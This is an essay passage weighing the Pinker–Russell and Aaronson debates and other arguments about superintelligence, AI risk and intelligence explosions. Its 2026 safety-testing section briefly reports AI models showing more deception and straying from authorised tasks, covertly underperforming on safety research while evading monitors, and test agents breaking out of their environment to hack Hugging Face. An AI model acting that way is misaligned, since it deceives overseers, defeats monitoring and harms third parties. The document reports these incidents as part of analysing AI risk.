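The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the conversation on 15 June 2020. In the discussion of existential risk, Pinker objected that the frightening scenarios all involve a machine with a single goal. He said that even a car is designed to do more than get from A to B quickly, since its designers also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

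Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". However many goals a system has, it must weigh them against each other, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. The danger comes from what the ranking leaves out, because a powerful optimiser will typically push an omitted thing to an extreme if doing so helps it achieve the goals it was given. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things people value, Russell said, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

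The harm from such an omission depends on what the developers leave out. Suppose people care about ten things, a machine has 100 units of effort to divide among them, and the benefit from each thing is the square root of the units it gets. An equal split gives each thing 10 units, for a total of about 31.6. If the developers forget one thing, the machine gives the other nine about 11.1 units each, for a total of 30. The loss is only 5 per cent, which fits Pinker's expectation of ordinary, fixable faults. But if the forgotten thing is breathable air, the loss is total, because the other nine are worthless without it.

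Pinker thought that no sane developer would leave out anything so important. He called the cancer cure that gives everyone tumours and the happiness machine that drugs everyone "exercises of human imagination" that have little to do with real engineering. Russell replied that the examples show that no simple objective will do. A very capable system would find actions its designers had never thought of, so they could not list in advance everything those actions might damage. He invited Pinker to write down the correct objective in his next paper and let others look for its flaws.

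They then disagreed about testing. Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic examples and still missed a bug that produced wrong answers. Trying to prove mathematically that the circuit was correct would have exposed the bug. An AI system is much harder to check, he said, because engineers have to work out how the system and the world will behave together.

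Statistics support his caution. If a system passes a million independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about three in a million. At a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures daily. This is tolerable for most products, because each failure does limited harm and helps engineers fix the next version. The figure also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a test that gave a system a real opportunity to take control would be too dangerous to run.

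Pinker answered that if complexity stops engineers from predicting everything a machine might do, it would also stop the machine from predicting everything people might do, so the machine could not have the near-miraculous powers that the scenarios assume. This is a fair objection to stories about flawless foresight, but it does not restore confidence in testing, because a machine can be hard to predict without being able to predict everything itself. A chess program beats its programmers, who cannot foresee its moves, even though it cannot calculate every line of play.

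Pinker and Russell's underlying disagreement was about the downsides of worrying. Pinker said that if a tiny chance of extinction justified any expense, people would also have to guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea. Both men used nuclear power as an example. Pinker argued that exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, while Russell blamed the industry for neglecting its own risks, which led to Chernobyl and turned the public against nuclear power.

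Pinker and Russell each conceded a good deal. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by strict limits on development or a way to make AI provably safe. He expected superintelligence by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did, and said that some of the scenarios worrying the existential-risk community were physically impossible. He also admitted that the machines he proposed, which would be uncertain about human preferences, might change those preferences instead of satisfying them.

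Pinker agreed that a powerful optimiser with a single goal "would be menace". He conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, and that they might need warnings against building one. He closed by saying that most of his assessment of AI matched Russell's, although he found the word "existential" unhelpful in discussions of safety. By this point they largely agreed about the likely outcome, but Russell thought this outcome depended on people discussing how things could go wrong, while Pinker thought the more exotic discussions wasted effort that should go to climate change and other known dangers.

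### Russell's bridges and Torres's criticism

Pinker had already quoted Russell in *Enlightenment Now*, using his remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it "building bridges". He also listed Russell among AI experts who are publicly sceptical that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe.

The list drew the sharper criticism. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, compared including Russell to calling Darwin a creationist, since Russell was one of the most prominent experts warning about the danger. Russell confirmed by email that this was "an incorrect characterization". Torres also complained that Pinker had taken other writers' words out of context. One of them, the political economist Eric Zencey, had written that apocalyptic thinking is seductive but did not mean that ecological fears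 were unfounded. Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, but Torres cited a count of at least 45, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university.

Pinker replied within days in a published email. He granted that Russell worried about poorly designed systems, but said the same article by Russell gave reasons for optimism and listed five ways of managing the risks. Pinker accused those who spread fear of AI of a "two-step" in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then announce that it must have safeguards. He wrote that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He defended the quotations as apt sayings that did not commit the people he quoted to his conclusions. He did not address the 45 projects.

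Torres was right about the list. Someone who thinks a danger is manageable can still believe it is real, and Russell is the best authority on his own views. But Pinker was right that Torres had offered little argument against his claim about safeguards and had relied heavily on expert opinion.

The bridge remark is harder to interpret because it can describe what engineers do or what they ought to do. Pinker reads it as a description, in which making AI safe is simply part of making AI. When he repeated it to Russell in 2020, Russell did not disown it, but he called the usual practice of giving machines fixed objectives "a completely broken way to design AI systems". On that view, AI researchers ought to treat safety as bridge-builders do but have not yet learned how. Russell added that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out that a certain design will lead to disaster, and he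 saw his own warnings as an example.

The same disagreement extends to the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived. The world spent about 100 billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing happened. Pinker treats this as a false alarm and notes that countries that made no preparations did fine. Torres's longer study, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter “Existential Threats”*, cites the United States Senate's final report, which concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they might have overspent by 30 per cent. If the Senate was right, engineering prevented the crisis, partly because of the loud warnings.

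The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström took Torres's side. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), he recalls explaining instrumental convergence at a panel in Brussels in October 2017. Minutes later, he writes, Pinker made the mistake the explanation was meant to prevent.

### Safety testing in 2026

Pinker's claim met an unusually direct test in September 2026. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

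OpenAI's engineers did what Pinker said engineers would do. They tested a product, found it inadequate and kept it off the market, at some disadvantage to themselves. But the case also supports premise 2, because a leading developer, using its normal methods and presumably trying to avoid deception, produced a model it judged too badly aligned to release. OpenAI had to train the model to find out how well aligned it was, whereas Russell's bridge-builders can usually calculate whether a design will stand before they build it.

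Testing also catches only the faults that show up in tests. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that another of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Systems can also do harm while they are being tested. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test broke out of their test environment to hack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In 2018 Pinker could truthfully write that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. These agents did not try to enslave anyone, but they did real damage before anyone had approved them for use.

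Pinker now distinguishes between AI safety, which he supports, and AI doom, which he rejects. The subtitle of his November essay lists this difference among its subjects. All these incidents are safety problems, since people survived them and could learn from them. Whether people will also survive later failures depends partly on how much time engineers have between versions.

In 2015 Pinker forecast that AI would progress in slow steps. He was right about the steps, since developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and none has become omnipotent overnight. But the steps came faster than he expected. Alexander lists several of his later doubts. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would go on failing at simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 then solved. In February 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Russell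 also misjudged the pace, predicting in 2020 that deep learning, the method behind today's models, would hit a wall unless researchers combined it with older ideas.

The fall in accident deaths that Pinker cites took decades, whereas OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the earlier model.

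## The objection that intelligence has no single scale

In his arguments about motives and engineering, Pinker accepts, at least for the sake of discussion, that a machine could become more intelligent than people. But he also doubts that "more intelligent than people" means much. If intelligence is not one thing, it is unclear what having more of it would mean. Premise 1 of the core argument, that people will build systems far more capable than themselves, would then be confused as well as uncertain.

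### Kelly's version and Pinker's

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, wrote a widely shared version of the objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He complains that technical people draw intelligence as a line on a graph, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, as if it were loudness in decibels. Such a line is easy to extend past the genius. Kelly's example is a graph in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

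Kelly finds five assumptions behind the expectation of a takeover and opposes each with what he calls a heresy:

| Assumption | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| We will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
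| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other media |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

He concludes that the five assumptions have no basis in evidence and that belief in a superhuman AI takeover is closer to religion. But the core argument does not need all five. A machine could be far more capable than people without thinking like them or having unlimited abilities. Only the first two heresies threaten premise 1. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a blog at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used the essay as its example of an unconvincing case against superhuman AI.

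Animals provide good evidence for this objection. A passage quoted in *On the absurdity of g* (2016) compares Clark's nutcrackers, birds of the crow family that remember where they hid thousands of seeds half a year earlier, with the writer, who cannot remember where he parked his car. The passage describes "many peaks of specialization" rather than a single ladder of minds. A nutcracker is better than a person at one kind of memory and worse at nearly everything else, and no single number can represent both facts.

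In the 2018 extract in Popular Science, Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is "a miraculous elixir" that could solve any problem and calls it "a contraption of gadgets". Each gadget is software with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children. Computers can take over some of these tasks, skip others, and do things people cannot, such as simulating the climate. Pinker traces the elixir idea to the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of all creatures from lowest to highest, and thinks it leads to nonsensical questions, such as when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".

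Kelly denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Pinker makes a different claim, that intelligence has no single ingredient that engineers could add more of. Pinker's claim can be true even if Kelly's is false. For example, no single ingredient makes a computer good, but a new laptop is better than one from 1995 at almost everything a laptop does.

The objection has resurfaced in 2026. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane explained why he finds the idea of intelligence problematic. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as whatever the tests test, and that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected some 70 expert definitions, no two of which fully agreed. Brock objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence,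 whatever it turns out to be, comes in quantities.

### Aaronson's sped-up Einstein

The most careful exchange on the subject took place on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. It grew out of emails about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and whether larger models of the same kind would stop making silly mistakes. Aaronson published the first round in June 2022 as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

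Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He wrote that most definitions of artificial general intelligence are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." The definition requires a goal because the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a player who wants to win and stupid for one who wants to throw the game. It also requires an environment because a strategy can suit professional rules and fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future would bring no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". He could not see why anyone would want one machine for everything when they could have the best possible driver, translator and dishwasher-emptier separately.

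Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead, an AI that does whatever Albert Einstein would do, but a thousand times faster. A year of Einstein's thought would take it less than nine hours, so an AI given the physics known in 1904 would find special relativity the same day and general relativity within the week. If the mind is a kind of computation, as Pinker also believes, such a machine is possible in principle, since it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, able to work together. He thought that almost anyone would call the result superintelligent. Whether people can build it would then be an engineering question, and he did not claim to know the answer.

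Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had trouble with quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save mankind. Bertrand Russell, another genius, had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to such a government. Pinker argued that a machine that gave such advice in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent. He wanted people to explain the mechanism that makes a thinker good at something before imagining more of it.

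Pinker also argued that speed does little for problems that grow exponentially, as the search for scientific theories must. This holds for a blind search. There are 2ⁿ possible theories that take *n* binary digits to write down, and a thousand is about 2¹⁰, so searching a thousand times faster would reach theories only ten digits longer. But Einstein did not search blindly. Aaronson called the objection a "switcheroo" because the simulated Einstein has the real one's talent for shortcuts as well as the extra speed. Pinker's separate objection was that experiments take time however fast the scientist thinks.

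A physicist who blogs about the field made a more damaging criticism in *Einstein-Years*. Einstein lived to 76 and spent his last decades on a unified theory without useful progress, which is some evidence of what extra time would do for him. The physicist attributes this less to age than to the nature of genius, which suits some problems and not others. A thousand years of Einstein might therefore stop producing useful work. But a century of physicists did find the Standard Model, the present theory of elementary particles, so the argument works again if the machine simulates a changing population of scientists. Aaronson loses little by this change, but it concedes something to Pinker, since the population succeeds by containing many different talents.

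### The debate over *g*

The second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, followed in July. The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends *g*, the general factor of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical measure of what the results have in common. Psychologists find it by giving many people a varied set of tests and applying factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The intelligence researcher Richard Haier insists on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the result is not a statistical artefact. Constantin asked why *g* should stop being meaningful above the highest human scores.

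Pinker answered that *g* is real, useful for studying differences between people, and "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with stronger engines also tend to have better sound systems, but the rating does not explain how an engine works or how to build a supercar. He added that if superintelligence means a very high IQ score, we have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

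A person who can repeat 20 digits probably has a large vocabulary too, so a test of digit memory is informative about people. It isn't informative about a pocket calculator, whose memory for digits has no connection with any other mental skill. A test can lose its meaning outside the population it was designed for. Richard Hanania, a writer who later discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggests in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that arguments over *g* have primed people to imagine one linear scale across species and machines.

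Pinker then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define them and would recognise them, but they correspond to nothing in nature, and no amount of steroids will give them to an athlete. Aaronson noticed that this was a different claim from the one in June, because a concept we could recognise in practice is coherent even if nothing ever fits it. He thought the remaining question, whether such a mind is physically possible, favoured his side. The width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited the size of the human brain, and it did not evolve to do algebraic number theory, so he thought it would be surprising if it were close to the best that is physically possible.

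In reply, Pinker denied that recognising a thing is enough to make it coherent. He noted that people in the 1960s expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are possible but difficult and pointless. Even driving, which has a simple goal and three degrees of freedom, had remained unsolved by AI for longer than he would have guessed, and he thought success was "years if not decades away". A machine that surpassed us at everything, he argued, would have to solve thousands of such problems. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar, orders food and does sums. The sceptic could sensibly doubt that one machine would ever do such unrelated things, and would be right about how hard each would be, but wrong to call the device incoherent.

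The general-purpose computer is an awkward example for Pinker because it can run any program, yet it works by comprehensible mechanisms, without any miraculous elixir. By the end of the exchange, much of the disagreement was about how soon a machine could do everything important that people do, and events can test those forecasts.

### One factor and uneven abilities

Intelligence can be a collection of gadgets and still have a general factor, as the invented scores below (out of 100) show. Systems A to D are successive AI models, and the last row gives a human expert's scores.

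| | Translation | Programming | Forecasting | Folding laundry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 35 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| System B | 70 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 46 |
| System C | 60 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 56 |
| System D | 95 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 81 |
| Human expert | 80 | 80 | 65 | 95 | 80 |

We can predict a system's score on a task by taking the four systems' average for that task and adding the difference between the system's overall average and the general average. System B is 5 points below the general average, and the systems average 55 in programming, so its predicted programming score is 50. Its real score is 40. Most of the other predictions are closer, and together the predictions account for 94 per cent of the variation between the systems within each task. Factor analysis is a more flexible version of this calculation that lets some tasks count for more than others.

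So one number describes these systems very well, although B translates better than C and D is clumsy with laundry. The number is a summary, and we can't infer the mechanism from it. It might reflect some common ingredient, or only that D's developers had more data and faster chips for every task.

The table also shows that comparison doesn't always need a number. D beats C at every task, so it is more capable on any scale that rewards doing better at each of them. B and C have no definite ranking, because each beats the other at something. The same is true of D and the human expert, even though D's average is a point higher. Mathematicians call an ordering like this, where some pairs can be ranked and others can't, a partial order. Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning in a case like that of D and the expert, but it would have one for a machine that beat people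 at everything.

### The 2026 letters on intelligence

Pinker restated the objection when he declined Alexander's challenge in September 2026. He said doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and on to machines, ending in perfect omniscience. He considers any intelligent system a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.

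Alexander replied that his argument needs no philosophical account of intelligence, only that each GPT generation is more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word and that a later one will pass us. The comparison between generations is sound. It doesn't require treating intelligence as an elixir, because a later model that does better at nearly every task outranks the earlier one on almost any scale. It is harder to show that a later model will pass us, because a series can rise forever without reaching a given level, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, and he is right that anyone who puts the ceiling just below human ability has to explain why. But models and people have such different strengths that machines may surpass us at more and more tasks over a long period, with no single moment of passing.

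Alexander also argued that *g* is not unique to humans. He cites work by Reader, Hager and Laland that found a general factor across primates, a study by MacLean and colleagues that he says found something similar in birds, and research that found one among rats. He thinks the factor may be as basic as the number of neurons. These findings count against the suggestion that general ability is peculiar to human test-takers. A general factor across species is still compatible with specialised abilities like the nutcracker's, just as the one in the table is compatible with system B.

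According to Alexander, AI shows the same pattern across generations: the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills. This is the evidence most relevant to premise 1, but it is easy to overinterpret, because almost any two abilities will correlate strongly in a sample running from GPT-2 to GPT-6, a period in which everything improved. A better test of a general factor would compare models of the same age and cost. Language models also all learn from similar text by similar methods. The pattern would look weaker if the sample included AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human and does nothing else.

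For a forecast, though, the cause of the correlation matters less than whether it will last. If more computing power and data keep raising many skills together, developers can produce a broadly superhuman system without understanding intelligence or believing in an elixir. Pinker's car rating fits this quite well, because the makers of expensive cars improve the engine and the sound system together, and a buyer can rely on that correlation.

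Pinker returned to intelligence in his November essay. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins scores his exchange with Alexander in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. The fictional Rand gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and she answers Alexander's phrase "significantly smarter than humans" with the question "Smarter at what?"

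Pinker's essay offers a partial answer. An abridged Chinese translation on the news portal NetEase, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026) ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), lists six things that would all have to happen before AI could exterminate us. The first is a truly superhuman AI, able to invent by itself the airborne, time-released nanobacteria of one doom scenario. Pinker calculates that for a 30 per cent risk of extinction, each of the six would need a probability of about 82 per cent. If the first were certain, the other five would still need about 79 per cent each. The objection to superintelligence therefore contributes little to this calculation, and the first condition is a feat of engineering that a machine either can or cannot perform.

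### Pinker's predictions about language models

Alexander treats Pinker's forecasting record as evidence against Pinker's theory of intelligence. He writes that at each generation of AI, starting around GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker seems to have found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent. This is unfair to Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that the programs "will surely get better" and in 2022 expected gadgets to improve. He also admitted that year that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. He was wrong about how far one method would go and how many skills it would produce.

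In the first round with Aaronson, Pinker considered whether scaled-up models would avoid the blunders that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of deep learning, had found in GPT-3. He answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought a model without an internal representation of the world could at best compensate with an astronomical amount of training data. Later models stopped making the blunders, as the trophy problem shows. Pinker had already said that such success would not prove that human language works like GPT-3, and that claim still holds. He noted that GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. But a machine can match people without learning as they do, as Pinker himself had said when he compared AI to aeroplanes.

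He also wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or legal brief, except to show off the program. He blamed its design, saying that it extrapolated text and had no way to take in or express intentions. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and people now use language models for all three tasks. His explanation was partly right, because extrapolation alone had not been enough. ChatGPT still worked by predicting text, but OpenAI had trained it further on human judgements of its answers so that it would do what users asked. OpenAI achieved this with more training, rather than with the separate theory of intentions that Pinker thought the field had neglected.

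In February 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. The length of software task that leading systems can complete has since doubled every few months, which is exponential growth on that measure. Nobody can say whether intelligence as a whole has grown exponentially, because there is no agreed unit for it. Pinker's own theory implies that the question has no answer, so it was odd for him to make that forecast.

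Pinker's caution about driving has held up better. Driverless taxis now work in several American cities, but they took years of engineering aimed at that one problem, as he had said. Language models are a bigger problem for the gadget theory. In 2018 he wrote in Popular Science that every AI system was good at its own task and could barely handle any other. A single model now translates, writes programs and proves theorems. It may well contain many separate mechanisms, but its developers did not have to design them one by one.

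### The abilities that premise 1 needs

All of this can be true even if intelligence has no single scale, because Premise 1 requires only that machines become far better than people at the tasks that confer power. Carlsmith's longer version of the core argument already takes this form, since its first step names research, strategy and persuasion rather than a quantity of intelligence.

Pinker's 2022 definition of intelligence, the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, works equally well. The goal can be control over money, computers and weapons, and the environment can be the present world. Whether a machine could outdo people at attaining that goal is then a meaningful question, although a difficult one. To do so, the machine would not need every human skill, such as folding laundry.

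Giving up the single scale does weaken the advocates' case, because they can no longer infer that a machine far above us in mathematics would presumably be far above us in persuasion too. They need separate evidence for each skill. An AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, is very little evidence that an AI could deceive a government. Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees also become somewhat less convincing, because they suggest that a machine would surpass us by a similar distance in every skill.

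Averages can also mislead because the weakest of the abilities a plan requires may decide whether it succeeds. System D has a higher average than the human expert, but it would fail at any plan that needed nimble hands, unless it could pay or persuade people to do the manual work. A sceptic who accepts Pinker's gadgets would therefore do better to ask which necessary ability machines will continue to lack than whether superintelligence is coherent. Uneven abilities could also make a system dangerous early. An AI that breaks into computers better than any human expert is a serious threat even if it cannot manage a household, and testers who wait for "human level" ability in general would notice the threat too late.

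## The objection that complexity and the physical world limit intelligence

A person can accept that machines will outdo people at many tasks and still doubt that they will far surpass us, or do so quickly. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that a mind can be intelligent without knowing how to build a better one. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that nobody can model a brain well enough to reproduce its abilities in software. Pinker and the computer scientist Ramez Naam argue that knowledge and manufacturing depend on slow interaction with the physical world. All of them challenge premise 1, and most also challenge the intelligence explosion that many advocates add to it.

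### Chiang on machines that improve themselves

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

Chiang rejected this reasoning in a March 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his conclusion that the idea becomes "less plausible" the more we examine its assumptions. The main assumption is that being intelligent includes knowing how to create more intelligence. A person with a superb memory may not know how neurons store memories, and even a complete theory of memory might not reveal how to improve it.

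The simplest version of this objection fails under Good's definition. A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task also surpasses AI researchers at AI research, and they have managed to improve AI. But the definition doesn't specify how hard the next improvement will be. If the difficulty rises faster than the machine's ability, each successor will take longer to build than the one before.

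Chiang does believe in recursive self-improvement, but he locates it "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, quotes this claim and mostly accepts it. The claim explains well how people came to have computers, since no individual could have invented them from nothing, but it does not obviously favour people over machines. A company with enough chips can run a huge number of copies of one model, and the copies can divide the work and share their results. AI laboratories today, where people and AI systems work together on the next system, are closer to Chiang's picture than to Good's solitary machine, and they are improving AI quickly.

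### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Chiang thinks an explosion is implausible. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2023, claim that even a machine with human-level general intelligence is impossible. Their argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. The only way to match human intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
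2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

They add that an AI could start an intelligence explosion only by persuading people to help it with very complicated projects, which would take general intelligence, so the explosion is impossible too. By "impossible" they mean mathematically impossible, like writing a program that can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. They hold that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of crows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reviewer looking for the best book-length technical argument against AI doom chose this book.

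The third step has the best support. For generations, for example, no one has been able to predict turbulent fluids exactly, and Landgrebe and Smith think that a solution would take a greater discovery than Newton and Leibniz's calculus. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, which is too weak for their conclusion.

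The first two steps are more doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith's *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* gives the climate as another system that models can never fully capture. Yet a climate model can produce realistic storms without predicting the weather on a particular day in 2060. Similarly, a machine could reason competently without predicting what any actual person will think next, and it might not need to resemble a brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, but the developers of language models did not begin with a mathematical model of the brain, and their systems now do many things that the book treats as out of reach. One part of the book argues that "conversation machines are doomed to fail". Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless kept their core argument in the 2025 second edition.

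Landgrebe and Smith compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is poor, because nature contains billions of general intelligences but no perpetual motion machines. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, and natural selection produced brains without modelling anything, so their argument could at most rule out one way of making a general intelligence.

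### Chip factories and Laplace's demon

In Popular Science, Pinker makes the objection without a theorem, by contrasting real thinkers with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real thinker, he argues, has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them. He writes that understanding "does not obey Moore's Law," the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, and adds that even all the text on the internet is finite data.

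Pinker then quotes Naam, who asks us to imagine being a superintelligent AI that has just designed a faster chip for itself. The AI still has to get the chip manufactured. Chip factories use enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world, and they need airlocks, filters and specialised equipment that somebody has to make, ship and test. Naam argues that manufacturing doesn't speed up just because the designer thinks faster.

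Naam's factory is a good answer to one old model of an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers that do the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the computers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Suppose that each doubling also requires six months of construction, however fast the computers think. They are then only four times as fast as at the start after four years, but about 4,000 times as fast after ten. If construction takes three years, they are still only four times as fast after ten.

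Construction time therefore rules out infinite capability, but whether it rules out very fast growth depends on how long construction takes. Ord proves that, in general, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. He considers this very unlikely. But rounds differ greatly in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and improving the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. AI developers can thus make a good deal of progress with the chips they already have, which Naam's example leaves out.

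A version of his objection applies to AI research, because experiments need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that self-improvement will stall if extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of computing power. For example, a million tireless researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

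Richard Hanania's 2023 argument that intelligence has diminishing returns led to his email discussion with Pinker. Weather forecasting shows how returns can diminish, even for a superintelligence. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day. A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can then predict about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more days.

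### A model of the returns to capability

Economists have a standard equation for growth that feeds on itself, and researchers now apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c · A^φ

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent φ (phi) represents the returns to capability, meaning how much present capability speeds up further progress. If φ is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress and growth is exponential. Below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate. Above 1, it more than doubles the rate, and the equation predicts infinite capability at a definite date. With A starting at 1 and c = 0.5, the results are:

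| Periods elapsed | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Ord notes that nobody in the field seems to expect a literal infinity. The equation would stop describing reality before reaching one, but a great deal could happen first.

Chiang, Pinker and Naam in effect claim that φ is low. Landgrebe and Smith claim instead that A has a ceiling below human level. No value of φ in this equation produces a ceiling. Capability reaches 100 after 3.6 periods if φ is 1.5, after 9.2 if φ is 1, and after 36 if φ is 0.5. Low returns therefore delay a given level of capability, perhaps by a very long time, but do not prevent it.

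The table also shows why people disagree. After one period the three columns are within 14 per cent of each other, so an observer with imperfect measurements could hardly tell which one describes the world, but after three periods the difference is very large.

Another difficulty is that A has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual scale for chess players. It looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Pinker's doubts about a single scale of intelligence therefore also affect the estimates of φ, but many changes of scale, including this one, do not affect whether capability would become infinite.

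### Thorstad's case against the explosion

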